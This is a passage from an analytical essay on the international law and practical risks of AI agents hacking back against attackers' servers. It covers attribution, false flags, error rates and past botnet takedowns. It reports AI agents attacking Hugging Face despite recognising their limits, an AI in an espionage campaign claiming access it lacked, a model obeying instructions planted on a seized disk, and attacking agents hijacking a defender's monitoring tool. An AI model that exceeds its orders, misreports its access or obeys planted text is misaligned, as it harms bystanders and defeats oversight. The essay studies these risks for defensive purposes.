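A state may use force in self-defence only against an armed attack, which the International Court of Justice treats as the gravest form of force. Most states judge whether a cyber operation qualifies by its scale and effects. The Manual's experts say that one that kills or seriously injures a number of people clearly does. France would include operations that cause considerable economic damage, and the United States treats any illegal use of force as an armed attack. Stroppa found no state or international organisation that had publicly called any cyber operation, including Stuxnet, an armed attack.

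Ransomware that locked a hospital's billing records would fall far short of an armed attack. If it shut down intensive care and many patients died, the victim state would have a serious argument that it had suffered one. An AI agent could not settle this from network data, because doctors would know about the deaths long before they appeared in any log.

State A would face further difficulties if a criminal gang was responsible. The International Court of Justice has twice confirmed its view that self-defence applies to attacks by states, and France agrees. Germany, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland and the United States accept self-defence against groups that act alone. Most of the Manual's experts also accept it if the state where the group operates is unable or unwilling to stop the group. State A can hardly argue that state B is unwilling if nobody has asked state B for help.

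Force must also be a last resort, and state A may use only as much as it needs to end the attack. In the hospital's case, blocking the server would usually be enough. The Manual's experts thought a reasonable mistake about the need for self-defence would excuse a state, but an earlier judgment of the International Court of Justice seems to conflict with that view. A state has no such excuse for a mistake about the law itself, such as setting the threshold for an armed attack too low in the agent's instructions.

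Many states would also allow self-defence against an imminent attack when waiting would mean losing their last chance to defend themselves. Haataja tests this with an imaginary defensive program called Chaos, which finds hostile code in state A's systems that could shut down the power grid or open dams. Chaos would have to decide who planted the code and whether they meant to use it soon, which depends partly on relations between the two governments. It could also delete the code, which would make force unnecessary.

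Margulies makes the best case for advance approval. In an all-out attack on a power grid, officials may have no time to find out whether their firewalls have held. Margulies suggests that they test their passive defences beforehand and set an agent to respond when an attack exceeds what those defences can stop. This is a sensible way to judge necessity in advance, because engineers can work out how a grid fails before anyone attacks it. It does much less to identify the attacker, which nobody can do before the attack begins.

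### The plea of necessity

The plea of necessity is better suited to action against hijacked servers. A state may break an obligation even to an innocent state if this is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. It does not have to prove a wrongful act, attribute the attack to a state or know who the attackers are. France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland include the plea in their published positions. Japan's police powers have quite similar conditions, requiring a risk of serious harm and an urgent need to act.

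The Manual gives an attack on critical infrastructure that severely harms public health as an example of when the plea may apply. But Schmitt stresses that the interest itself must be essential, not just the infrastructure. If ambulances can take the hospital's patients elsewhere, the attack may not threaten public health gravely enough, but an attack that closed every hospital in a region probably would.

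The "only way" requirement is also strict. State A would have to rule out restoring backups, asking the hosting company for help and asking state B. It would have a strong case for copying the keys if the backups had failed, patients were in danger, nobody in state B answered and the keys were about to disappear. It would have almost no case for wiping the server, because that would destroy the keys it needed.

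State A also cannot plead necessity if it contributed to the situation, or if its response seriously impairs an essential interest of state B. Copying the keys would leave the clinic working. Shutting down the server might not seriously impair such an interest if the clinic were small, but it could if the server also held records for much of the country's health system. Schmitt warns that failing to foresee such harm would not excuse state A. The experts disagreed on whether necessity ever permits force, and France insists that the measures be peaceful.

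Stroppa thinks agents might seem better suited to necessity than to countermeasures or self-defence, because they would not have to identify a responsible state. But France treats invoking necessity as a political decision that a government must make case by case. On that view, a standing order for an agent to invoke necessity whenever ransomware hits a hospital would be unlawful, however well the agent performed. An agent could still check whether the hospital's backups worked and whether the decryption keys were on the server, and report this to the officials who decide.

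### Retorsion

Retorsion is unfriendly but lawful conduct, so a state can use it without proving a wrongful act or attributing the attack. Traditional examples are expelling diplomats and ending voluntary aid. In response to a cyberattack, a state can block traffic from abroad, slow an intruder down, watch the intruder in a honeypot or send the attackers a warning. State A could do all of this whether the hospital's attackers were criminals or spies for state B or state C.

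Stroppa concludes that autonomous systems could cautiously carry out retorsion without human intervention. This permits less than it may appear to, because most of the technical examples take place inside the defender's own network, which makes them passive defence.

Acts that reach into an adversary's network are harder to classify as retorsion. Stroppa accepts that hacking back to collect information might qualify if it amounts to lawful espionage, but not if it damages data or systems. Stroppa also suggests that a system could gain access to an adversary's network without using it, and leave the next step to the government. That does not satisfy Stroppa's own test, which limits autonomous retorsion to acts that clearly do not risk breaking the law, because in the view of France, Iran and the African Union, access alone may be a violation. Advance approval for retorsion is therefore safest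 when the agent stays inside its own network or sends only messages that nobody could mistake for an intrusion.

### Legal requirements and technical limits

Stroppa's main finding is that autonomous systems could not be expected to comply with the law on self-defence, countermeasures and necessity without human involvement. This finding combines claims about what the law requires with claims about what machines can do. The legal claims are well founded. A state may take countermeasures only if another state has wronged it, and its response must be proportionate, whether a person or a machine makes the assessment.

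The technical claims are out of date. Stroppa, whose most recent sources date from 2023, argues that nobody can encode qualitative assessments and human judgement in a computer program. Haataja similarly considers some of the political judgements in self-defence unsuitable for coding. Today's language models can read a diplomatic statement or a damage report and produce a reasoned assessment without programmers having to write a formula for gravity or proportionality. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, the AI system sorted stolen data by its intelligence value, which is a qualitative judgement about context.

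A reasoned assessment can still be wrong. The same system reported access that it did not have, and an agent that invented a fact about the server in state B could base a logical legal argument on it. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised the limits on their actions but carried on, which is a different problem from the one Stroppa feared, that software would fail to recognise the limits on its actions.

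Access to information is another obstacle to letting an agent attribute an attack, and a more capable model would not remove it. Legal attribution may depend on intercepted conversations, human sources or what another government says in private. If a state gave all of this to its agent, the agent would carry secrets into a server that the attackers control, where it would read text that they may have written to manipulate it. It would be safer for officials to make the attribution and give the agent only the conclusion and the address it is authorised to enter.

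Most of this is compatible with Schmitt's argument that autonomy creates "dilemmas of fact, not law". On that view, the rules are the same whether a person or a program carries out the operation, so an agent's countermeasure would be lawful if it met every condition. Haataja says much the same about Chaos and self-defence. Stroppa's finding is therefore best read as a prediction that agents will make unlawful mistakes, and better agents could weaken that prediction. The French view of necessity differs because it reserves the decision for a government, however good its software becomes.

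To test the prediction, researchers could give agents the evidence available at each stage of past attacks and ask them to identify the responsible state, the lawful options and the likely damage. They could compare the answers with those of experienced government lawyers and with what investigators later established. Some cases should contain too little evidence for any answer, since an agent that always finds a justification would be dangerous. Even an agent with an excellent score might still exceed its orders during a real operation.

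Haataja compares a planned attack on one known system with an automatic hack-back. A state planning an attack can study the target and predict the effects. An automatic hack-back is riskier because its target becomes known only during the attack, and the software then has to work out the facts and the law together. This is a strong reason to require approval for each operation. Once officials have identified the server, learned who owns it and chosen a justification, the agent's task is much more like a planned operation.

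The Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (2026) reports on a workshop that American and Dutch military academics held in November 2025, mainly about armed conflict. Some participants thought AI changes cyber operations in degree but not in kind, so existing law is generally sufficient. Others replied that the technology is developing too fast to treat that conclusion as settled.

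The participants agreed more readily that commanders will struggle to judge whether it is reasonable to rely on a particular system. Available tests often cannot make them much more certain, and a fast attack leaves little time to check. On common readings of the law of armed conflict, it may be reasonable in those circumstances to act on an AI system's output without verifying it. That argument is weaker for peacetime countermeasures, where most of the Manual's experts would not excuse even a reasonable mistake.

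### How the rules may develop

A new treaty is unlikely to settle these disputes soon. In the Lieber Institute's *CyCon Comes of (AI) Age* (2026), a review of the CCDCOE's annual conference, Rain Liivoja calls broad treaty reform of the law of armed conflict unrealistic for now. Liivoja expects the law to develop through national legislation, operational guidance and the positions that states publish. Those positions may become evidence of binding custom, so a government that announces that urgent cases need no notice may help create a rule that other states can use against it.

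The CCDCOE began a five-year project in 2021 to revise the Manual as Tallinn Manual 3.0. Liivoja's review still uses the 2017 edition. A new edition could address autonomous agents directly and take account of the many national positions published since 2017, but it could not make states agree about sovereignty or notice.

The International Committee of the Red Cross is developing a "digital emblem", a marker that identifies computer systems belonging to protected medical units in wartime. Participants tested a version in a CCDCOE exercise in 2025, and the project has since moved towards real-world use. The design lets a visitor check for the emblem without revealing that it is doing so, so an agent could look for it before acting against a server. But the emblem would give no new legal protection, and only medical services that qualify under the law of armed conflict could display it. The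 clinic in state B would probably have no emblem, because the state is at peace and the clinic keeps its records on a commercial server.

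## The risk of hitting the wrong party

Because no emblem marks the server as off limits, the hospital's agent has to work out whose it is before entering. Security specialists call this attribution, which covers three different findings. Technical attribution identifies the machine that sent the hostile traffic. Personal attribution identifies the people who control the machine, who may remain unknown even when the defender is sure about the machine. State attribution establishes whether a government is responsible for what those people did.

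### What each finding takes

Technical attribution requires little more than the hospital's own records, such as traffic logs and the address in the malware's settings. An agent can usually match these within minutes. Attackers can forge the source address when they only send traffic, as in a flood, but ransomware that takes orders from a command server needs a real address so that the infected computers' replies reach it. The hospital can therefore trust the address it sees, but that address belongs only to the last machine in the chain. To trace the attackers one step further back, the hospital needs logs from the hosting company in state B, and perhaps from several other companies after that.

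Identifying the person behind an attack depends on evidence such as who rented the server, how they paid, what hours they work and which tools they have used before. Hosting companies and banks hold much of this evidence and may want a court order before releasing it. An attacker may stay anonymous for days or for years, depending on how careful they were.

Attributing an attack to a state usually also requires secret intelligence, and it can take months, as CSIS warns, when the attacker is a criminal group with possible government ties. Even Anthropic, whose product the attackers were using, did not publicly blame China for the 2025 espionage campaign until two months after detecting it.

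Different responses require different kinds of attribution. Blocking the server requires only technical attribution, because the hospital wants the traffic to stop regardless of who is sending it. Wiping the server requires personal attribution, because the harm depends on whose machine it is. A countermeasure requires state attribution. An agent that acts within seconds will normally have only technical attribution, which is enough for very little beyond blocking.

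### Hijacked machines, shared addresses and loose ties

If the attackers are using a hijacked server, even a perfect trace leads to another victim. The defender may not be able to tell this from the traffic, because the server sends the same commands whether the attackers rent it or have broken into it.

Even a defender who identifies the attackers correctly can hit someone else if the attackers use shared hosting. One network address may serve hundreds of websites, and flooding it with traffic cuts off all of them.

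For some criminal groups, there is no clear answer to whether a state is responsible. CSIS gives the example of scam compounds in East Asia, which observers believe have ties to the Cambodian and Thai ruling elites, or at least their tacit approval. Tacit approval falls between state control and independence, but an agent that has to label a group either "state" or "criminal" will pick one and may report it as fact. The American presumption that a group is non-state would decide the label without adding any evidence.

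Arctic Wolf's *The Line Between Defense and Offense Just Moved. Here’s What Comes Next* calls attribution, rather than legal authority, the real bottleneck for the new American programme, and recommends checking targets continuously. Arctic Wolf sells defensive monitoring, which gives it a commercial reason to favour defence, but continuous checking makes sense given how quickly attackers change machines.

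### Olympic Destroyer

Attackers can also plant false clues, known as false flags, to make someone else look responsible. In the best-known case, malicious software took down the organisers' website and wireless network during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, on 9 February 2018. Some spectators could not print their tickets. Researchers named the software Olympic Destroyer, and within days they had found resemblances to Russian, Chinese and North Korean malware.

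The most persuasive clue pointed to Lazarus, a North Korean group. When programmers build a Windows program, their tools can leave a hidden record in the file of the tool versions used. The record in one Olympic Destroyer file exactly matched the record in earlier Lazarus malware. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky then found that the record did not match the rest of the file. It listed older tools than the programmers had used, because someone had copied it from a Lazarus program.

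About two weeks after the ceremony, the *Washington Post* reported that American intelligence officials blamed Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU, and believed it had tried to frame North Korea. Russia had a motive, because Olympic officials had barred it from competing under its own flag over doping. In October 2020, more than two and a half years after the attack, American prosecutors charged six GRU officers over this and other operations.

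An automatic system that compared malware samples would have treated the forgery as its best evidence because it was an exact match. A current model could probably run Kaspersky's check in minutes if asked. But a forger who expected the check could copy more of the file, and the agent would have no obvious sign that it needed to look further. An agent approved in advance to strike when it found a known group's "fingerprint" might have attacked North Korean machines before the closing ceremony.

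### When the attacker is an AI agent

The makers of Olympic Destroyer had to know Lazarus's files in detail, but AI may make some kinds of imitation much easier. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.6 the public profiles of five state hacking groups, including Lazarus and the GRU unit behind Olympic Destroyer. The agents attacked two simulated networks defended by other AI agents, in 20 runs of about six hours.

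In the ten runs on a company network, the attacking agents always broke in. Depending on the group, between 55 and 80 per cent of the techniques they used appear in the real group's entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. Every agent began by scanning the network, looking for services and guessing passwords. Differences between the groups appeared only after the agents had got further in. This is a problem for quick attribution, because a fast response would do most good in the opening stage, when the five groups looked identical.

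In eight of those ten runs, the attackers also took over Velociraptor, the defenders' monitoring tool, and sent commands through it. An agent that traced those commands to their source and struck back would have hit its own side's security system.

The study's subtitle refers to "the collapse" of attribution based on attackers' methods, a stronger claim than its evidence supports. Balassone and colleagues measured how far the agents' techniques overlapped with the profiles, not whether experienced analysts would name the wrong group. Many intruders use the same common techniques, so some overlap would occur anyway. The agents also wrote no custom malware and did not hide their traces, both of which analysts study closely. The lead researchers work for Alias Robotics, a company that sells AI security tools. Still, the experiment shows that an attacker can now copy a group's general style with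 little more than a page of instructions.

*Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026), co-written by two of the creators of Mantis, addresses the narrower question of what software is attacking rather than who is running it. Its method places decoy services inside the defender's network. One offers valuable passwords, but only after the visitor writes a short record of the change it is making. Models have recognisable writing habits, so the wording helps identify the model. Another test holds a request open to measure how long the attacker's software waits. The method picked the right model from 15 candidates about 90 per cent of the time, and the right agent software from four candidates 92 per cent of the time. Agents told to give a false name still revealed something through their writing.

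This information is useful, and a defender can collect it without touching anyone else's machine. But thousands of people may use the same model, so knowing which model was used does not show who is responsible. The accuracy figures also come from choosing among a set of known candidates, and a real attacker may use a model outside that set.

The number of agents also makes it harder to identify an attacker. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) describes Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where about 17,000 people ran more than 1.5 million agent accounts. If one person used 90 agents in an attack, the agents might look like 90 separate attackers. Csernatoni and Pawlak expect existing attribution methods to keep working, but with more machine-generated false signals.

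Sometimes nobody intended the attack. A perfect investigation of the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face would have led to OpenAI, where no one had chosen the target. Investigators often reason from motive, but the people responsible for this attack had none. An operator who didn't intend an attack wants it to stop as much as the victim does, so a message is likely to work better than a counterattack. Identifying the model could show the victim which company to contact, unless the attacker is running a downloadable model on private hardware.

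### Tests of language models on attribution

*AthenaBench* (Alam, Bhusal and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models name an attacker from a written description. It used 100 public reports on hacking groups, reworded and with the groups' names removed. GPT-5 named the right group in 39 per cent of cases, GPT-4o in 35 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 31 per cent. GPT-5 reached 63 per cent when it could search the web. The rewording made the answer harder to look up, but some of that gain may still come from finding other people's accounts of the same campaign, which would not exist on the first day of a new attack.

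Other tests produced much higher scores. In *CyLens* (2025), GPT-4o attributed 40 per cent of threats to the right actor, while two smaller models built for security work managed about 80 and 84 per cent. Meng, Tang and colleagues report 89 per cent for GPT-5 on linking activity to an actor in *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025). Their tasks came partly from multiple-choice tests, which may explain much of the gap with AthenaBench. Choosing from a list is easier than naming a group unaided, and it works only if the culprit is on the list.

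The same study also tested whether models could spot false flags. GPT-5 did best of 15 models, with an F1 score of 0.68, where 1 is perfect and both missed cases and false alarms lower the score. It was noticeably worse at detecting false flags than at matching activity to a suspect. Meng and colleagues found that models often mistake widely available tools for the signature of one group, a mistake that helps anyone planting false clues.

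*Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, 2025) tested a task closer to state attribution. It gave three older models the name and description of each of 86 groups and asked for the group's country of origin. The models were right 70 to 78 per cent of the time, even though they had been told the group's name, and identifying the group is most of the work of attribution. When asked for the type of group, such as criminal or state, two models scored only 2 per cent, which is so far below guessing that the scoring may be partly to blame. GPT-4o's confidence about the country differed from its accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points.

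Scores on such tests depend heavily on how researchers calculate them. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited eight security benchmarks, including AthenaBench, and found that one technical choice could change a model's score by more than 80 points. Names make scoring especially difficult because companies use different names for the same hacking group. In another study, one model's precision at extracting group names rose from 39 to 57 per cent once the scoring treated aliases such as Winnti Group and APT41 as the same answer.

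*From Unreliable to Usable* (Qian, 2026) is the most relevant study for an agent with authority to act, because it examines what happens when someone tampers with the evidence. Qian added one false sentence to each of 45 reports, blaming an uninvolved organisation for the attack. DeepSeek-V4-Flash accepted the false culprit in 73 per cent of cases and GLM-5.3-Flash in 96 per cent, both with high confidence. These are cheap models, and Qian did not run this test on the more capable GPT-6.1-Sol, which might resist better. However, GPT-6.1-Sol did about as well as DeepSeek-V4-Flash at identifying the right group from unaltered reports.

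When the models named the wrong group, they usually picked a name that the report mentioned only as background, and they rarely invented one. Asking the same question several times did not reliably expose the mistake. When Qian ranked the named groups by how consistently a model repeated them, 11 of the first 13 were wrong, so a rule that let an agent act on its most consistent answers would have started with mostly wrong groups.

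An intruder can plant instructions on any machine the agent will search. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) describes a model that found a planted note on a seized disk, considered it and obeyed it anyway. The paper's demonstrations show why a model's conclusion about a suspect's computer needs support from evidence the suspect could not have written. They used models running on local machines, so they do not show how often the strongest systems would fail.

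### Why an accurate system still picks wrong targets

Suppose someone builds a system that is much better than any of these at deciding whether the machine behind an attack belongs to the attacker. If the system decides that it does, the hospital's agent may disable the machine. The following figures are illustrative.

Of 10,000 incidents, 200 (2 per cent) come from a machine that the attacker owns, and the other 9,800 come from machines that belong to someone else. The system correctly flags 190 (95 per cent) of the attackers' machines and wrongly flags 98 (1 per cent) of the others. An agent that acted on every flag would hit 288 machines, and 98 of them, about 34 per cent, would be wrong targets.

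The system classifies almost 99 per cent of all incidents correctly, and a third of its strikes still go wrong. Innocent machines outnumber guilty ones by 49 to 1, so a small error rate among them produces many mistakes. Statisticians call the 2 per cent the base rate. If p is the base rate, s the share of attackers' machines that the system flags and f the share of other machines that it wrongly flags, then:

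probability that a flagged machine is the right target = s × p / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

Detecting more of the attackers' machines would barely reduce the share of targets that are wrong. Even if the system flagged all 200, 33 per cent of its targets would still be wrong. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent would reduce that share to about 5 per cent. Adding a second check with the same error rates would reduce it to below 1 per cent, but only if the second check's mistakes were independent of the first system's. It would therefore have to use separate evidence, such as the hosting company's records.

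Attackers can also change these numbers. If defenders began disabling attackers' own machines, attackers would have more reason to use other people's. If the base rate fell to 0.5 per cent, about two thirds of strikes would hit the wrong target, even with the same software. False flags also raise the false alarm rate, so a rate measured on past cases may be too low when an attacker is trying to frame someone.

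### How sure a defender must be

Whether a given error rate is acceptable depends on what is at stake. Let B be the benefit of a correct strike, H the harm of a mistaken one and q the probability that the target is right. On average, acting brings a benefit of q × B and a harm of (1 − q) × H. It is worth acting only if the benefit is larger:

q × B > (1 − q) × H, which is the same as q > H / (B + H)

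B should include only what the action would achieve beyond the best safer option. Otherwise, B for wiping the server would include stopping traffic that the hospital could have blocked instead.

Blocking the server at the hospital's boundary has a large benefit because it cuts the attackers' link. A mistaken block stops some harmless traffic until someone lifts it. With a benefit of 95 and a harm of 5, in arbitrary units, the hospital needs to be only 5 per cent sure. Once the block is in place, wiping the server adds little benefit, while a mistake could permanently destroy a clinic's records. With a benefit of 10 and a harm of 190, the hospital would need to be 95 per cent sure.

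When the system in the example flags a machine, it is right about 66 per cent of the time. That is easily accurate enough to justify blocking the machine, but not nearly enough to justify wiping it. Even the version with a tenth of the false alarms would only just be accurate enough for wiping. Blocking is safer than this comparison suggests, because it works as intended whenever the traffic is hostile, whoever owns the machine.

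The formula is only as reliable as the estimates of H and q. The agent seldom knows what else the server is running, so H has to be an average over everything it might be running, including the rare case of a system that keeps patients alive. The hospital also has a reason to underestimate H, because it receives the benefit while a stranger suffers the harm. Someone other than the defender should therefore set the threshold. Making a state liable for honest mistakes, as most of the Tallinn Manual's experts would for countermeasures, also discourages underestimating H. q has to come from measured results on comparable cases, because a model's own confidence may be based only on a sentence that somebody planted.

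### Does disabling a hijacked machine help its owner?

Supporters of active defence can object that this calculation overstates the number of mistaken strikes. Criminals already control a hijacked server, so disabling it frees the owner from them and protects the criminals' other victims. Baker made a milder version of this argument when he defended looking around on a bystander's machine.

The objection has some force for careful removal of the attackers' program. If the removal works and damages nothing, the owner is better off, and H for that action may be small. The objection is much weaker for shutting down or wiping the server. The clinic loses its records whether criminals or rescuers destroy them. It may have preferred to keep the compromised server running for another day while it moved its patients' files elsewhere. Other customers on the same hardware, who never had an intruder,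 gain nothing.

Even a clean removal may not last. The attackers can come back unless someone also fixes the weakness that let them in, and an owner who does not know about the operation has no reason to look for that weakness. Removal can also erase evidence of what the attackers took.

The server's owner is usually the best judge of whether the cyber operation would help, and the hosting company can often reach the owner. If nobody can reach either of them, the hospital has also lost its best chance of finding out what else the server is running.

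## Harm to bystanders

Even if the hospital identifies the right server, disabling it can harm bystanders such as the clinic in state B. The best guide to how this happens is the seven cases below, in which governments, companies and one anonymous programmer changed or cut off other people's computers. None of them used an AI agent, but in most of them software acted on thousands of machines without a person deciding about each one.

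### Cutting malware off from its controllers

In April 2011, the US government took over Coreflood, a botnet that recorded people's keystrokes to steal from their bank accounts. With warrants and a restraining order from a federal court in Connecticut, it seized five command servers and 29 web domains and put its own servers in their place. Infected computers regularly contacted the criminals' servers for commands, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Takes Action to Disable International Botnet*. When infected computers in the United States made contact, the substitute servers sent back a command that made Coreflood stop running.

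The command the government sent to Coreflood changed very little on the victim's computer. Whenever the computer restarted, Coreflood ran again, requested instructions and received the same command. If the command had caused trouble, the government could have stopped sending it, and owners could opt out.

Requests from American computers fell from nearly 800,000 a day to under 100,000 within about a week, as CIO's *Court order cripples Coreflood botnet, says FBI* reports. The number of computers behind those requests is unknown, because one machine could send several a day and the government did not collect the data needed to tell machines apart. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Supplemental Memorandum in Support of Preliminary Injunction* (2011) puts the botnet's decline at nearly 90 per cent in the United States and more than 75 per cent abroad, where computers received no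 stop command. Much of the decline therefore probably came from the seizure, which kept Coreflood from updating and let antivirus companies catch up. But the command also stopped the theft at once, so one hospital network, with 2,000 of its 14,000 computers infected, could concentrate on repairs instead of trying to limit data loss.

The FBI could also make Coreflood uninstall itself. *Declaration of Briana Neumiller* (2011), an FBI agent's statement to the court, reported successful tests on computers that the bureau had deliberately infected. The government still planned to send the command only to identifiable victims who consented in writing. Those victims included three airports and about 20 hospital or health care companies, where a faulty command could have done serious harm.

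The police operation against Emotet in 2021 began in a similar way but ended with the malware's removal. Emotet spread through email and let criminals install other malware, including ransomware. Emotet had disabled a North Carolina school district's network for about two weeks and cost the district more than $1.4 million, so leaving it in place would also have harmed people.

In January 2021, Germany's BKA replaced an update for the Emotet malware on one of the criminals' servers with its own file, which infected computers downloaded as a routine update. The file changed the malware's encryption keys and replaced its list of the criminals' servers with a list of police servers. In an FBI affidavit, *Application for a Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means*, Newman (2021) counted about 1.6 million computers worldwide that had shown signs of infection since April 2020. More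 than 45,000 appeared to be in the United States, and about 2,000 American computers had received the file by 19 February. The FBI obtained American warrants as a precaution, although foreign police had placed the file.

A timer in the same file uninstalled Emotet from roughly one million remaining computers on 25 April, according to WaterISAC's *Emotet Effectively Exhausted* (2021), but left behind any other malware that Emotet had let in. An early public report had given the date as 25 March. Hasherezade and Segura (2021) of the security company Malwarebytes explain that the code counted months from zero, so its month 3 was April. Specialists who had the code misread when it would act, and an official with a few minutes to approve an agent's script could easily do the same.

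Newman's affidavit describes the new keys and the new server list but does not mention the removal in April, so a judge relying on it could not weigh the risk of that step. WaterISAC noted some uncertainty about whether the removal included American computers.

The criminals had hidden behind hijacked web servers without the owners' knowledge, so those servers are the closest match to the one in state B. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*, the FBI told more than 20 American hosting companies about the compromised addresses on their networks, and its staff abroad alerted authorities in more than 50 countries. Hugging Face did much the same when it turned to Modal.

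### Deleting malware from other people's computers

In April 2021, the FBI deleted files that hackers had left on victims' servers. The hackers had used previously unknown flaws in Microsoft Exchange, a program that runs email servers, to plant web shells, which are small scripts that let them return later. Owners removed thousands of these scripts after public warnings, but hundreds remained at the end of March. A federal court in Texas authorised the FBI to remove one group's remaining scripts over 14 days.

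For each web shell, FBI staff entered the password, copied the script as evidence and sent a command that deleted the file at the shell's exact location. They had first tried the command on an FBI server and briefed an outside expert, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Motion to Partially Unseal Search Warrant and Related Documents and [Proposed] Order* (2021). The warrant did not let them copy other content or alter how the servers worked.

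Such a narrow change also left much of the problem in place. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Court-Authorized Effort to Disrupt Exploitation of Microsoft Exchange Server* (2021) acknowledges that the operation did not fix the flaws in Exchange or look for other malware. Hackers could have broken into an unpatched server again the next day. The FBI emailed the servers' owners, or their internet providers if it had no address for them, though it had asked the court for permission to delay notice by up to 30 days.

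French police had already cleaned far more computers by exploiting a flaw in a worm called Retadup. A worm is a program that copies itself between computers, and this one used its victims' machines to generate cryptocurrency for criminals. The antivirus company Avast found the flaw in Retadup's communication with its command server. Anyone who controlled the server could remove the worm without running extra code on victims' computers, as The Hacker News (2019) reported. The server was in France, so Avast proposed this to the Gendarmerie, one of France's national police forces, in March 2019. The police received the go-ahead in July, according to Packt Hub (2019). By Avast's own count, the operation neutralised 850,000 infections, so a decision made in France changed software on computers mostly in Latin America.

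The Gendarmerie's cyber unit later worked with the security company Sekoia.io against PlugX, spying software that American authorities attribute to hackers paid by the Chinese government. PlugX had a built-in command to delete itself. The command made it erase its files and the settings that started it with Windows, then shut down, leaving a temporary script to delete the program, its folder and the script itself. The FBI's *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Ninth Search and Seizure* states that the bureau tested the command and found no effect on legitimate files.

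The FBI removed the PlugX malware from about 4,258 American computers and networks between August 2024 and January 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*. It had to return to court every two weeks, and by the ninth application it could tell the judge how many addresses it had reached and that the clean-up was proceeding steadily.

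Sekoia let each country's authorities decide whether to clean infected computers, as SecurityWeek reported, though it could have tried to clean them everywhere at once. Aime and Meslay (2024), in *Unplugging PlugX*, a presentation of the company's research, counted 2.5 million IP addresses in more than 170 countries over six months. The company built a portal where authorities could choose which of their own networks to clean. The system sent 59,475 removal messages to 5,539 addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal*. That is almost 11 per address, which suggests that many computers shared an address or that some were reinfected. PlugX spreads through USB drives, and the commands could not reach drives that were unplugged.

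### Repairs that caused outages

In August 2003, a worm called Blaster was infecting Windows computers around the world. An anonymous programmer released a second worm, Welchia, apparently to clean up after it. Nobody had authorised this. Welchia entered each computer through the same flaw as Blaster, deleted Blaster, installed Microsoft's patch, restarted the machine and searched for others to enter.

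Welchia infected thousands of computers on the US Navy's network and brought web services for 50,000 users almost to a standstill. The Navy's antivirus software had kept Blaster out, so Welchia caused an outage that Blaster had not. Navy staff were still testing Microsoft's patch because earlier patches had caused problems, according to Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003). Welchia therefore forced a repair that the Navy had good reason to delay.

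The Welchia worm made computers download a patch. Time's *Attack Of The World Wide Worms* explains that when too many computers on the same network did this at once, the traffic brought the network down. Welchia also slowed systems at Air Canada, and the State Department lost its CLASS computer system for a few hours.

The worm also reached cash machines at two financial institutions, because the machines ran a version of Windows with the same flaw. When the machines began scanning for other computers to infect, the banks' security systems detected the unusual traffic and automatically cut them off, according to HITB's *Nachi worm infected Diebold ATMs* (2003), which uses another name for Welchia. An automatic repair had triggered an automatic defence, which put the cash machines out of service. An active defence agent could easily cause the same kind of chain reaction, because its entry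 into the server in state B would look like an attack to any security software there.

On 30 June 2014, Microsoft obtained a court order that gave it control of 23 domains belonging to No-IP, a service that gives a computer a fixed web name even if its network address keeps changing. The service suits home cameras and small businesses' servers, but criminals used it too. Microsoft planned to block about 18,400 malicious names and pass everyone else's traffic through.

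No-IP's marketing manager told Krebs on Security (2014) that Microsoft's systems could not handle the volume. No-IP's *Details on Microsoft Takeover* (2014) reported that nearly 5 million names stopped working and 1.8 million customers' websites and devices became unreachable. The outage is not in doubt, though No-IP had a grievance and an interest in reporting large numbers. *No-IP Domain System Users Return Online After Microsoft Takedown* (Lemos, 2014) reported that Microsoft returned the domains after two days and that the last users waited nearly a week for service to return.

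The digital rights group EFF calculated that 99.6 per cent of the names that failed had nothing to do with Microsoft's complaint. It also objected that Microsoft had gone to court in secret. No-IP, which knew best how much traffic its domains carried, had no chance to tell the judge. Google's action against IPIDEA was narrower, because it targeted the domains behind one suspect network, not those of a general service with millions of unrelated customers.

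### How a correct target leads to other victims

The server in state B combines several of these dangers. Like No-IP's domains, it serves both innocent users and criminals, so switching it off harms both. The damage may also extend beyond the clinic, because a pharmacy might check prescriptions against the clinic's records and an ambulance crew might look up allergies there. The hospital's agent could list every program on the server without learning that the pharmacy or the ambulance crew relies on those records.

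Unexpected software is another danger. The security company ImmuniWeb published a warning that the Emotet removal might damage computers with unusual configurations. The cash machines of 2003 show how unusual those computers can be. A server may run an old database version that nobody has dared to update, and a deletion that is harmless on a current version could stop the old one from starting.

Tests reduce this risk, but a large operation requires testing on many computers. If a removal command works on all 300 computers in a trial, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 divided by 300, or 1 per cent, by a common statistical rule of thumb. Across the 850,000 infections in the Retadup operation, that rate would mean 8,500 failures. The rule also applies only if the trial computers resemble the infected ones, which is doubtful for hospital equipment and other machines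 that a police laboratory doesn't own.

Starting small would help with both problems. If Microsoft had redirected one No-IP domain and watched it for a day before redirecting the other 22, it might have found the capacity problem while most customers were still online. An agent can follow such a schedule, as long as it checks whether innocent users still have service as well as whether the attack has stopped.

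Wiping the server would also destroy evidence that the clinic and the police may need. The FBI avoided part of this problem in 2021 by copying each web shell before deleting it. Hasherezade and Segura suggest that the three-month delay in removing Emotet may have given administrators time to check their computers for other infections. Copying the whole server would preserve the most evidence, but it would also give the hospital the clinic's patient files, so a better rule is to copy only what is about to be deleted, as the FBI did.

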